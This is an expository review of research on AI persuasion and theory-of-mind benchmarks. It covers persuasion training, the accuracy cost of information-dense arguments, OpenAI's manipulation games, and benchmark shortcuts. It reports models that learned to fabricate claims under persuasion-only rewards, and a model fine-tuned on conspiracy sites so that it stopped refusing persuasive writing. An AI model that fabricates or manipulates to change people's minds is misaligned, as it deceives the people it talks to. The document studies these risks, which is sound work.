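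### Training the weights on changes of opinion

A more direct method would be to reward a model for changing people's minds and adjust its weights accordingly. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this using reinforcement learning and real people's measured opinions. The closest study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), used a form of preference optimisation.

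They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites to make it comply. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from an Anthropic dataset in which people had rated a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Finally, they took pairs of arguments for the same claim in which one had clearly shifted its reader's rating more than the other, and trained the model to prefer the more effective one. The training signal was therefore change in human opinion, measured on a fixed set of arguments rather than on the model's own attempts.

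The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The average shift, on the study's own scale, was 0.103 for the model trained only on conspiracy websites, 0.178 after fine-tuning on arguments and 0.185 after preference optimisation. Fine-tuning increased the shift by 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation added 0.03, which is not significant. The reported group sizes and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −0.05 to +0.06 on the study's scale for the effect of preference optimisation, so its gain could be about three-quarters as large as the one from fine-tuning. Both stages also used the same dataset, so the model may have had little left to learn from it in the second.

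The benefit of fine-tuning does not necessarily contradict the null result from Hackenburg and colleagues, because the two experiments started from very different models. Hackenburg's Llama models were general chatbots with instructions to persuade, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites. Fine-tuning may have helped mainly by teaching that model to write a normal argument. The whole Dalmiere experiment also calls for caution, because GPT-4's texts moved people no more than a neutral text did, despite using a persuasive prompt and personal information about the reader. GPT-4-Turbo was clearly persuasive in the earlier single-message experiment.

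Reinforcement learning needs many trial conversations, so researchers use simulated listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can significantly improve how well even small models persuade these listeners. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the persuader is rewarded after each turn for how much it changes a listener model's belief, and what it learns carries over to listener models that were not used in training.

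These results show that a model can learn to persuade other models, which may not be the same as learning to persuade people. For example, *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trains a model to solicit donations using rewards from learned predictors, but the predictor of whether someone would change their mind explained only about 6% of the variation. A model trained on rewards from such a weak predictor may learn to exploit its errors.

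The training can also teach dishonesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded two small Qwen3 models only for shifting a simulated listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the 8-billion-parameter model's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. After 100 training steps, the models made more than six fabricated claims per game, up from about one.

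### Information as the mechanism

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that post-training and prompting increase persuasion largely by getting models to provide more information. Their first evidence comes from randomly assigned prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others described a technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing" (drawing out the listener's views before arguing).

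The most effective prompt was the information prompt, an instruction to present a lot of facts and evidence. It moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, an improvement of 27%. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, and both moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic one. Changing the prompt, without any training, therefore added about as much persuasion as reranking did for the Llama models.

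The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call its information density. The counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

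To measure how much this explains, they predicted the number of claims in each experimental condition from its model, prompt, training method and use of personal data. They then compared how well these predicted counts and the conditions themselves explained people's final opinions. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' post-training.

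The number of claims explains the success of reranking less well. Reranking led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, or 15%. Each claim may matter more in conversations that contain few of them. Otherwise, the reward model must have selected replies that were better in some other way, such as being more relevant to what the person had just said.

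In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly restricted the flow of information by slowing some AI persuaders to human typing speed and cutting their messages from about 294 words to 55. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice the drop in their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

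This is good evidence that the amount an AI writes affects how persuasive it is. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because the limits also changed the length and speed of the replies. However, persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. The drop was also smaller than the 7.5 points expected if each of the 25 lost claims had added 0.30 points, which suggests diminishing returns.

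### The cost in accuracy

The 2025 study also checked whether the claims were true. A model with web search rated each of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of human fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy. But the changes that clearly increased persuasion also reduced accuracy.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that are accurate (percentage points) |
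|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, Llama 3.1 | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reranking, Llama 3.1 | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information, Llama 3.1 405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The information prompt also reduced the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under the other prompts. The model made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so participants saw roughly twice as many true claims but more than four times as many false ones.

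Larger models were more accurate when they all had the same fine-tuning, but larger commercial models were not always more accurate than smaller ones. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5.

The evidence suggests that these models' false claims are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also not more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

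The fabrication test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion with different data. The total number of claims predicted a condition's persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75), and true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

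If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a model may become more persuasive by adding false claims once it runs out of facts, though not by replacing facts with them. Training that rewards only persuasion would then do nothing to discourage fabrication, which grew quickly under such a reward in the simulated-listener experiments.

### Personalisation and the combined effect

Personalisation had only a small effect, although many people feared it would make AI persuasion especially powerful. The researchers tried three methods: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal data such as age, education, party and ideology, and giving such data to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point in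 any experiment. Arguments that persuade one person apparently tend to persuade others too, so tailoring them adds little.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation would be. They predicted the most persuasive conditions from one part of the data and measured the effect in another, so that lucky results would not inflate the estimate. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 26.1 points. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, four times the usual number, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

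## Do reasoning models persuade better?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how well a model persuades people before and after reasoning RL while keeping everything else the same, so nobody has yet shown whether reasoning RL makes a model more persuasive. This is the central gap in the evidence on persuasion. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that a model can persuade well without reasoning training and can still persuade rather badly after it.

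### Thinking mode when the listener is another model

The most detailed study of written reasoning and persuasion, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), had seven models try to persuade one another in pairs. Three of them (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B) have a thinking mode that can be switched off, so the researchers tested those three with it on and off.

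One task used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers kept only the questions that the listener first answered correctly. The persuader then argued for a particular wrong answer, which it was told to assume was completely true, and succeeded if the listener switched to that answer. Another task used 1,000 debatable claims, and the persuader tried to move the listener one step between support, neutrality and opposition.

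When the persuader kept its reasoning hidden, thinking mode made little consistent difference. On the MMLU questions, it changed the success rate by −8.7 percentage points for Gemini, −2.4 for Qwen3 and +1.7 for Hunyuan. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking sometimes led the persuader to include conflicting material in its argument. That is plausible, because the persuader had to defend a wrong answer, and working through the question may expose the error. If so, the drop may not carry over to political opinions, where there is usually no correct answer. The comparison also tests only the thinking mode, not the training behind it.

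The researchers also ranked the models by their mathematics scores. Models with lower scores were easier to persuade but not clearly worse at persuading others. Turning on the listener's thinking mode cut the persuader's success on MMLU by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and 10.4 points when it was visible. In these experiments, reasoning helped the listener more reliably than it helped the persuader.

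### What visible reasoning adds

Showing the persuader's reasoning to the listener had a much larger effect, raising success on MMLU by an average of 21 points. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text for one pair of models, in which Hunyuan-7B tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B.

| What the listener saw in place of the reasoning | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 |
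| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3 |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9 |
| Gemini's reasoning about the same question | 32.4 |

The real reasoning added 19.5 points, and meaningless padding added 16.0, about four-fifths as much. Repeating the conclusion worked better than the real reasoning.

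Further tests measured the effects of length and repetition separately. With 20 tokens of padding, the success rate was 47.0%, hardly above the baseline, but with 1,000 tokens it was 67.8%. Messages that stated the conclusion once and filled the rest of the space with padding succeeded about 73% of the time, and stating it ten times did no better. This listener therefore responded to a clear statement of the conclusion and to the length of the message, but repetition added almost nothing.

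The content of the reasoning still mattered when it undermined the argument. Gemini's reasoning reduced success well below the level with no reasoning, possibly because it sometimes raised doubts about the answer Hunyuan was defending. But these results give no sign that better logic is more persuasive, and the padding would have earned no credit on a test of mathematical reasoning.

### Developers' tests of GPT-4.5 and a reasoning model

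In early 2025, OpenAI published a comparison that comes closer to testing scale against reasoning. *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes the model as the product of scaling up unsupervised learning, which here means pretraining, and contrasts it with o1 and o3-mini, which came from scaling up reasoning. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests, compares it with deep research, a web-research agent. The agent runs on an early version of o3, a reasoning model (OpenAI, *Deep Research System Card*, 2025).

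The persuasion tests were two simulated games, both with GPT-4o as the target. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist trying to get money from a character who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model, but deep research, running without web access, took the largest share of the available money, 21%. GPT-4.5 often asked for only $2 or $3, which made a payment more likely but kept the total low.

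In MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to make its target say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research 24%, which was worse than GPT-4o. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, deep research solved 68% of the problems and GPT-4.5 solved 38%. Better coding skill therefore doesn't always come with better skill at this kind of manipulation.

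Pretraining scale probably doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI optimised deep research for browsing the web but tested it without browsing. GPT-4.5's post-training may also have suited casual conversation better. OpenAI warns that the scores are probably lower bounds.

The GPT-4.5 card lists only these two games as persuasion tests. It leaves out ChangeMyView, an earlier OpenAI test that compares a model's arguments with ones people wrote on a Reddit debating forum. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* mentions two persuasion evaluations with human judges, but that reasoning model came out before GPT-4.5, so the cards do not compare GPT-4.5 with a reasoning model on human judgements. OpenAI wrote at the time that it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence campaigns often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which short games do not capture.

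Google DeepMind has since put more weight on experiments with people. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. In March 2026, the company described an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and cause severe harm, and said that it also bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its manipulation studies (Google DeepMind, 2026). An automatically generated summary on endigest reports that the research included nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, and that success in one area, such as finance, did not predict success in another, such as health. If that is right, a single persuasion score describes a model poorly, however it was trained. Tests like these are meant to measure how dangerous a finished model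 is, and they do not show which stage of training made it dangerous.

### Why people may respond differently

The padding experiment and OpenAI's games measure influence over another language model. People would probably respond very differently to a page of meaningless tokens, since they would immediately see that something was wrong. The listener in the padding experiment was also a fairly small model that had to reply with a single letter. The correct answer was always option A and the target always option D, so any preference the listener had for certain letters could have affected the rates. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two options, the pattern across models stayed the same but the absolute rates changed.

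GPT-4o is a stronger model to use as the target of persuasion, but the $100 it gives away in MakeMePay is imaginary. A model may also respond unusually well to text written in its own style, which could make it easier for other OpenAI models to persuade GPT-4o. Tests of whether people change their sincere opinions have neither problem.

Visible reasoning may still influence people for reasons other than its quality. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants judged a series of candidates, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then revise their decision. They were randomly assigned to see no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust in the AI and made them rely less on knowledge that only they had. The experiment varied the reasoning shown, not the model's training, so it suggests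 only that a reasoning model could gain influence simply by displaying its reasoning. Many commercial systems show only a summary of the reasoning or hide it, which would limit this advantage.

Length probably matters to people too, but mainly when the extra words add information. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims mattered more than the number of words.

### Comparisons with human listeners

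The best available comparisons with people come from Chen and colleagues. The least persuasive model overall in their August 2025 experiment was Grok 4, a reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, did about as well. Conversations with GPT-4.1 raised support for in-state tuition by 19.0 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for Grok 4, and raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 11.7 points, compared with 12.7 for Grok 4. On the original five-point agreement scale, GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead on both issues. Yet Grok 4 had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge and reasoning, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3.

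Grok 4 was also in the November 2025 experiment, so it is a rough baseline for the newer models. Averaged across the two issues, GPT-4.1 was 0.4 points behind Grok 4 in August, while GPT-5, which unlike GPT-4.1 has reasoning training, was 3.8 points ahead of it in November, a gain of about 4 points. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew by about 3.5 points, from 3.4 with Claude Sonnet 4 to 6.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though both of those models can reason before they answer. OpenAI's gain may therefore have little to do with reasoning in particular.

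This calculation is only suggestive. Unlike in August, every chatbot in November argued against the participant's existing view, and the margin of error on each gain is about as large as the gain. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also differ in far more than reasoning training.

Other studies with people lack even this comparison. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) had o3 and human persuaders try to persuade other people to choose a particular policy. The researchers recruited 152 people and analysed 184 attempts. Because o3 was the only AI persuader, the experiment cannot show whether its reasoning training helped.

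*This House Debates AI* also provides evidence that a model can do well in debate without any reasoning training. Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates. It won 51.2% of them, according to independent raters, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Winning a rater's vote requires arguing over several turns and answering objections, but it doesn't necessarily mean the rater's opinion changed.

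### Contests with expert persuaders

The strongest evidence of how persuasive current models are comes from a paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, released in June 2026 and revised in November. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three measured how much text conversations about British policy issues persuaded participants, who were not told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

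The researchers worked unusually hard to find and motivate good human persuaders. They held a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

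| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During about eight hours of coaching, forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching improved their effect by only 1.0 point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

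In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effects of the political conversations also shrank. After five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

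These contests show that AI can beat skilled humans in text conversations, but they reveal little about reasoning training. The AI persuaders were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. ChatGPT-4o is not a reasoning model. The other five come from model families with reasoning training, but the paper's main text does not give their thinking settings.

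AI beat the debate champions, probably without much use of thinking mode. Outside the slowed-down condition, the average delay before an AI reply was under one second, and a model that first wrote out a long chain of reasoning would normally take longer. The models' weights could still carry benefits from reasoning RL.

Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the contests, and Claude models also came first in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Several of the models they beat were also reasoning models, so Claude's lead probably comes from something other than reasoning, such as its pretraining data or how Anthropic trains it to converse.

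### Does plentiful information favour reasoning?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it can deliver. When they adjusted for the logarithm of the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was small and not statistically significant. The logarithm implies that each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion.

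The coaching results fit this explanation fairly well. Coaching led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to 4.6. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims, which is about three doublings from 4.6, and was 4.1 points more persuasive than the coached debaters, or about 1.4 points per doubling. At this rate, coaching should have added about 0.9 points, and it added 1.0.

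The restricted AI fits this pattern less well. At the same rate, making 12 claims instead of 37 should have lowered its persuasive effect by 2.3 points, but the effect fell by 4.2. It also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive as they were. Short messages may leave too little room to explain why a fact matters, or each claim may persuade more when it comes from a skilled human. The chat software probably also widened the gap between the AI and the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

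Speed alone cannot explain why some models persuade better than others. Even small language models write much faster than people, yet the smallest model in the 2025 conversation experiments hardly changed anyone's mind. A model also needs useful things to say, and it learns most of its facts in pretraining, so scale plausibly plays a role. How many of those facts it offers depends heavily on post-training and on its instructions.

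The role of reasoning RL is less clear. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking and ordinary models from seven families on reasoning benchmarks. The thinking models corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for the ordinary models, and they also tested more hypotheses and expressed more uncertainty. Planning was about equally common in both groups on the two benchmarks where the study compared it most directly. Self-correction could prevent some false claims, but this might do little for persuasion, since false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones.

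A reasoning model might even be less persuasive if the uncertainty it expresses in its hidden reasoning also appeared in its reply. Chen and colleagues rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies and found that people changed their minds less when the model hedged or acknowledged trade-offs. The strategy most strongly associated with persuasion was urging the person to take some action, such as signing a petition. These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way, because a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree.

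The same study also casts doubt on how general the information mechanism is. In these conversations, citing sources and numbers was not associated with persuasion. An instruction to use facts and evidence, copied from the 2025 experiments, increased the effect of two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 17.4 to 20.3 points) and Grok 4 (from 10.4 to 13.7). But it reduced the effect of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 (from 20.4 to 11.0), which has reasoning training, and GPT-4.1 (from 17.1 to 12.7), which does not. How well a model uses information in conversation seems to depend more on its developer's other training choices than on whether it has had reasoning training.

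Reasoning could still help in ways that counting claims would miss. A model that thinks before it replies might work out which objection matters most to the person and choose the one fact that answers it. This would help most when the model can't send long, fast messages, as in the restricted condition. The average delay of 92 seconds in that condition left plenty of time for thinking, so the researchers could have tested this by switching thinking on and off, but they did not report such a comparison.

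## Does reasoning training help models infer what others think?

Maya puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the kitchen. While she is away, Tom moves them to a jar. Where will Maya look for her keys when she comes back? She will look in the drawer, because she did not see Tom move them and still believes they are there. Answering "the jar" would confuse where the keys are with where Maya thinks they are.

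Now suppose Maya was watching through the window and Tom did not notice her. "Where does Tom think Maya will look?" is a second-order question. Maya knows the keys are in the jar, but Tom does not know that she knows, so he expects her to look in the drawer.

Reasoning models have mixed results on questions about what others think, even though these questions resemble the step-by-step problems used in reasoning RL. They seem better at tracking who knows what, and they cope better with unusual wording, but they do not consistently beat ordinary models on broader tests. Training on questions about mental states produces much larger gains, at least in small models, though only part of the improvement carries over to new tests.

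### Early results and a lasting objection

Michal Kosinski opened the debate in 2023 by reporting that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic theory-of-mind tests, although nobody had trained them for the task (*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short history). Later work found that larger models do better than smaller ones. In one study that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, even GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. Tomer Ullman objected that small changes to the wording made the models fail. In one classic test, a character reads a misleading label on a closed bag and forms a false belief about what is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the contents, and the model still gave the answer to the original version.

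*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models do better on false-belief questions but worse on true-belief questions, in which the character knows where the object is. A model that treats every such story as a false-belief test would produce this pattern. Adults also find true-belief questions slightly harder, but their gap is much smaller. A test with only false-belief questions can therefore make larger models look more capable than they are.

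### Reasoning models against ordinary models

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, of nine models on three tests. In Hi-ToM, characters move objects, leave rooms and sometimes deceive each other, and the questions go up to fourth-order beliefs (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks). ToMATO asks what the speakers in a conversation believe, want, feel, intend or know, up to the second order. ToMBench covers a similar range of mental states in short stories.

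The nine models make five pairs, with GPT-4o in two of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model.

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
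| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning model scored higher in every pairing on ToMBench, lower in every pairing on ToMATO, and higher in two of five on Hi-ToM. Many of the gaps are small. In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues reported Hi-ToM scores of 66.5% rather than 69.4% for DeepSeek-V3, and 52.5% rather than 58.6% for Qwen3-32B without thinking, so a difference of two or three points between two models means little alone. The consistent direction on ToMBench and ToMATO is more informative. None of the pairs isolates reasoning RL, for the reasons given earlier. Still, R1 is far ahead of V3 in mathematics and has no comparable lead on these benchmarks.

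The gains on ToMBench were largest on questions about beliefs. Averaged over the five pairs, the reasoning model scored 6.3 points higher on these questions, between 2 and 3 points higher on questions about emotions and knowledge, and about the same on questions about desires and intentions. Working out what someone believes often means working out what they saw, which is the part of theory of mind most like a logic puzzle. Reasoning RL may therefore make models better at tracking what people saw and believe without improving their understanding of why people do things.

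### Overthinking or unfinished answers?

Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning harms performance on hard questions about minds. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3% at its highest, though the setting made almost no difference on the other two tests. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, with a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. R1's score also fell from 98.8% on plain factual questions to 19.6% on fourth-order ones, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8%.

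A limit on output length may also explain R1's errors. The researchers capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. A token of English text averages about four or five characters, so the cap falls at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, where R1's errors cluster. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning gives no answer and would presumably be marked wrong. The deepest questions need the longest reasoning, so the cap would affect them most, and the results would look much like overthinking. Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many answers were cut off.

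Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its Hi-ToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That is about 15 points higher than with thinking off, so moderate reasoning helped a lot once the model was sure to finish. Qwen3-32B did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens, which is barely below the general cap, so the limit shortens the reasoning very little but still makes the model answer.

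*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Gong's paper, gives mixed evidence. It reported 70.6% for DeepSeek-R1 on Hi-ToM, almost 16 points above Gong's figure, while GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning, scored about 60% in both papers. But Qwen3-32B with thinking on scored only 55.2% in *Social-R1*, compared with 68.0% in Gong's paper, so the cap cannot be the only difference between the two set-ups.

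Unfinished answers could also explain o3's decline, because hidden reasoning normally counts towards an output limit, but it is unclear whether the cap applied to o3. They are a less convincing explanation for the losses on ToMATO, where R1's wrong answers were less concentrated among very long responses. Overthinking may well be real, but the size of its effect is unknown. Running the same models with a much higher cap and counting the unfinished answers would be an inexpensive way to settle the matter.

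The question format also affects scores. Hi-ToM offers 15 possible answers, and removing them raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking on from 48.1% to 62.9%. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues read some of the written reasoning and concluded that the reasoning models often looked for justifications for one of the options instead of working forward from the story. Checking 15 options also uses up tokens, so the token cap may have lowered the reasoning models' scores here too.

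### Steadier answers to reworded questions

Reasoning models look better in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, who wrote new questions based on Ullman's modifications so that models could not have seen them in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, as well as Claude with thinking on and off. Across 14 modified questions, Claude earned 10 points with thinking and 7 without it, and the other three reasoning models earned between 9 and 9.5. Thinking made less difference on standard tests, where most models were nearly perfect. Claude scored the same in both modes on stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs. On a test of long stories with nested beliefs, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without it.

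One of Claude's mistakes suggests that thinking makes it more reliable on the first attempt at problems it can already solve. In the question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had packed the box and written the label.

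De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mainly makes models steadier at using an ability they already have. That fits their results, but it is a hypothesis, because they tested no base models, and Claude with thinking off is not a base model. They suggest a better test, which gives the base model and the reasoning model k attempts at each question and counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly each time, its chance of solving the question is

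1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the base model catches up with the reasoning model when both are given more attempts per question, it already had the ability. A base model that is right 30% of the time would solve a question within ten attempts 97% of the time. Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to this test, though, because random guessing among four options also succeeds within ten attempts 94% of the time. The test would need open-ended answers, or someone would have to grade the explanations.

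Nearly every model failed on two of the modifications, with or without thinking. One put the object in a transparent container, and the other put it on top of something instead of inside. In one question, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu would see the flower as soon as he returned, but Claude, with thinking on, called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail because they cannot picture the scene. Claude's response also supports a simpler explanation, that it matched the story to a familiar test and missed the detail that made it different.

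More reasoning can strengthen this habit. De Haan and colleagues reprint older scores on a reworded version of ToMi, a set of stories based on the Sally-Anne test. When o3-mini went from low to high effort, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions, leaving the average at 64.0%. Larger models show the same trade-off, but it is not universal. OpenAI's o1 improved on true-belief questions with more effort, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ was much better at true-belief questions than at false-belief ones.

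The same collection includes FANToM, a conversation test with a stricter score that gives credit only when a model answers every question in a related set correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.9% and o1-preview 44.4%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 3.3. These results fit the idea that reasoning makes a model more consistent, but reasoning training does not guarantee it, since o3-mini never scored above 1.9%.

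### Tests that a simple rule can solve

To find the shortcuts mentioned earlier, Zhong and colleagues showed a language model sample questions and answers from each dataset and asked it to propose simple rules. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions. They flagged a dataset if a program scored at least 20 percentage points higher than guessing or always choosing the most common answer. They also checked whether superficial features revealed the answer, such as an option's length or its overlap with the story.

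Hi-ToM had the worst shortcut problem, and the 95% rule described earlier applies to it. For a question that begins "Where does Sophia think…", the rule is to answer with the object's location when Sophia left the room, ignoring everyone else in the question. This is right 99% of the time on third- and fourth-order questions, which are supposed to be the hardest. ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM also had strong shortcuts. In one type of FANToM question, an option saying that the text does not provide the information was always wrong.

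This makes the Hi-ToM results in Gong's study harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 60% and 65% on questions of every order from first to fourth, even though each order adds another person's beliefs to track. A model that partly relied on a rule like Zhong's would show this flat pattern. V3's large lead over R1 on the deepest questions may therefore have little to do with inferring what others think.

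Shortcuts also explain some large gains from training. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions in the style of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Reinforcement learning raised a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on fourth-order questions from 23.8% to 85.8%, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its replies became 88% shorter. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone often matched or beat reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues concluded that models may be able to pass these tests without simulating anyone's mental state.

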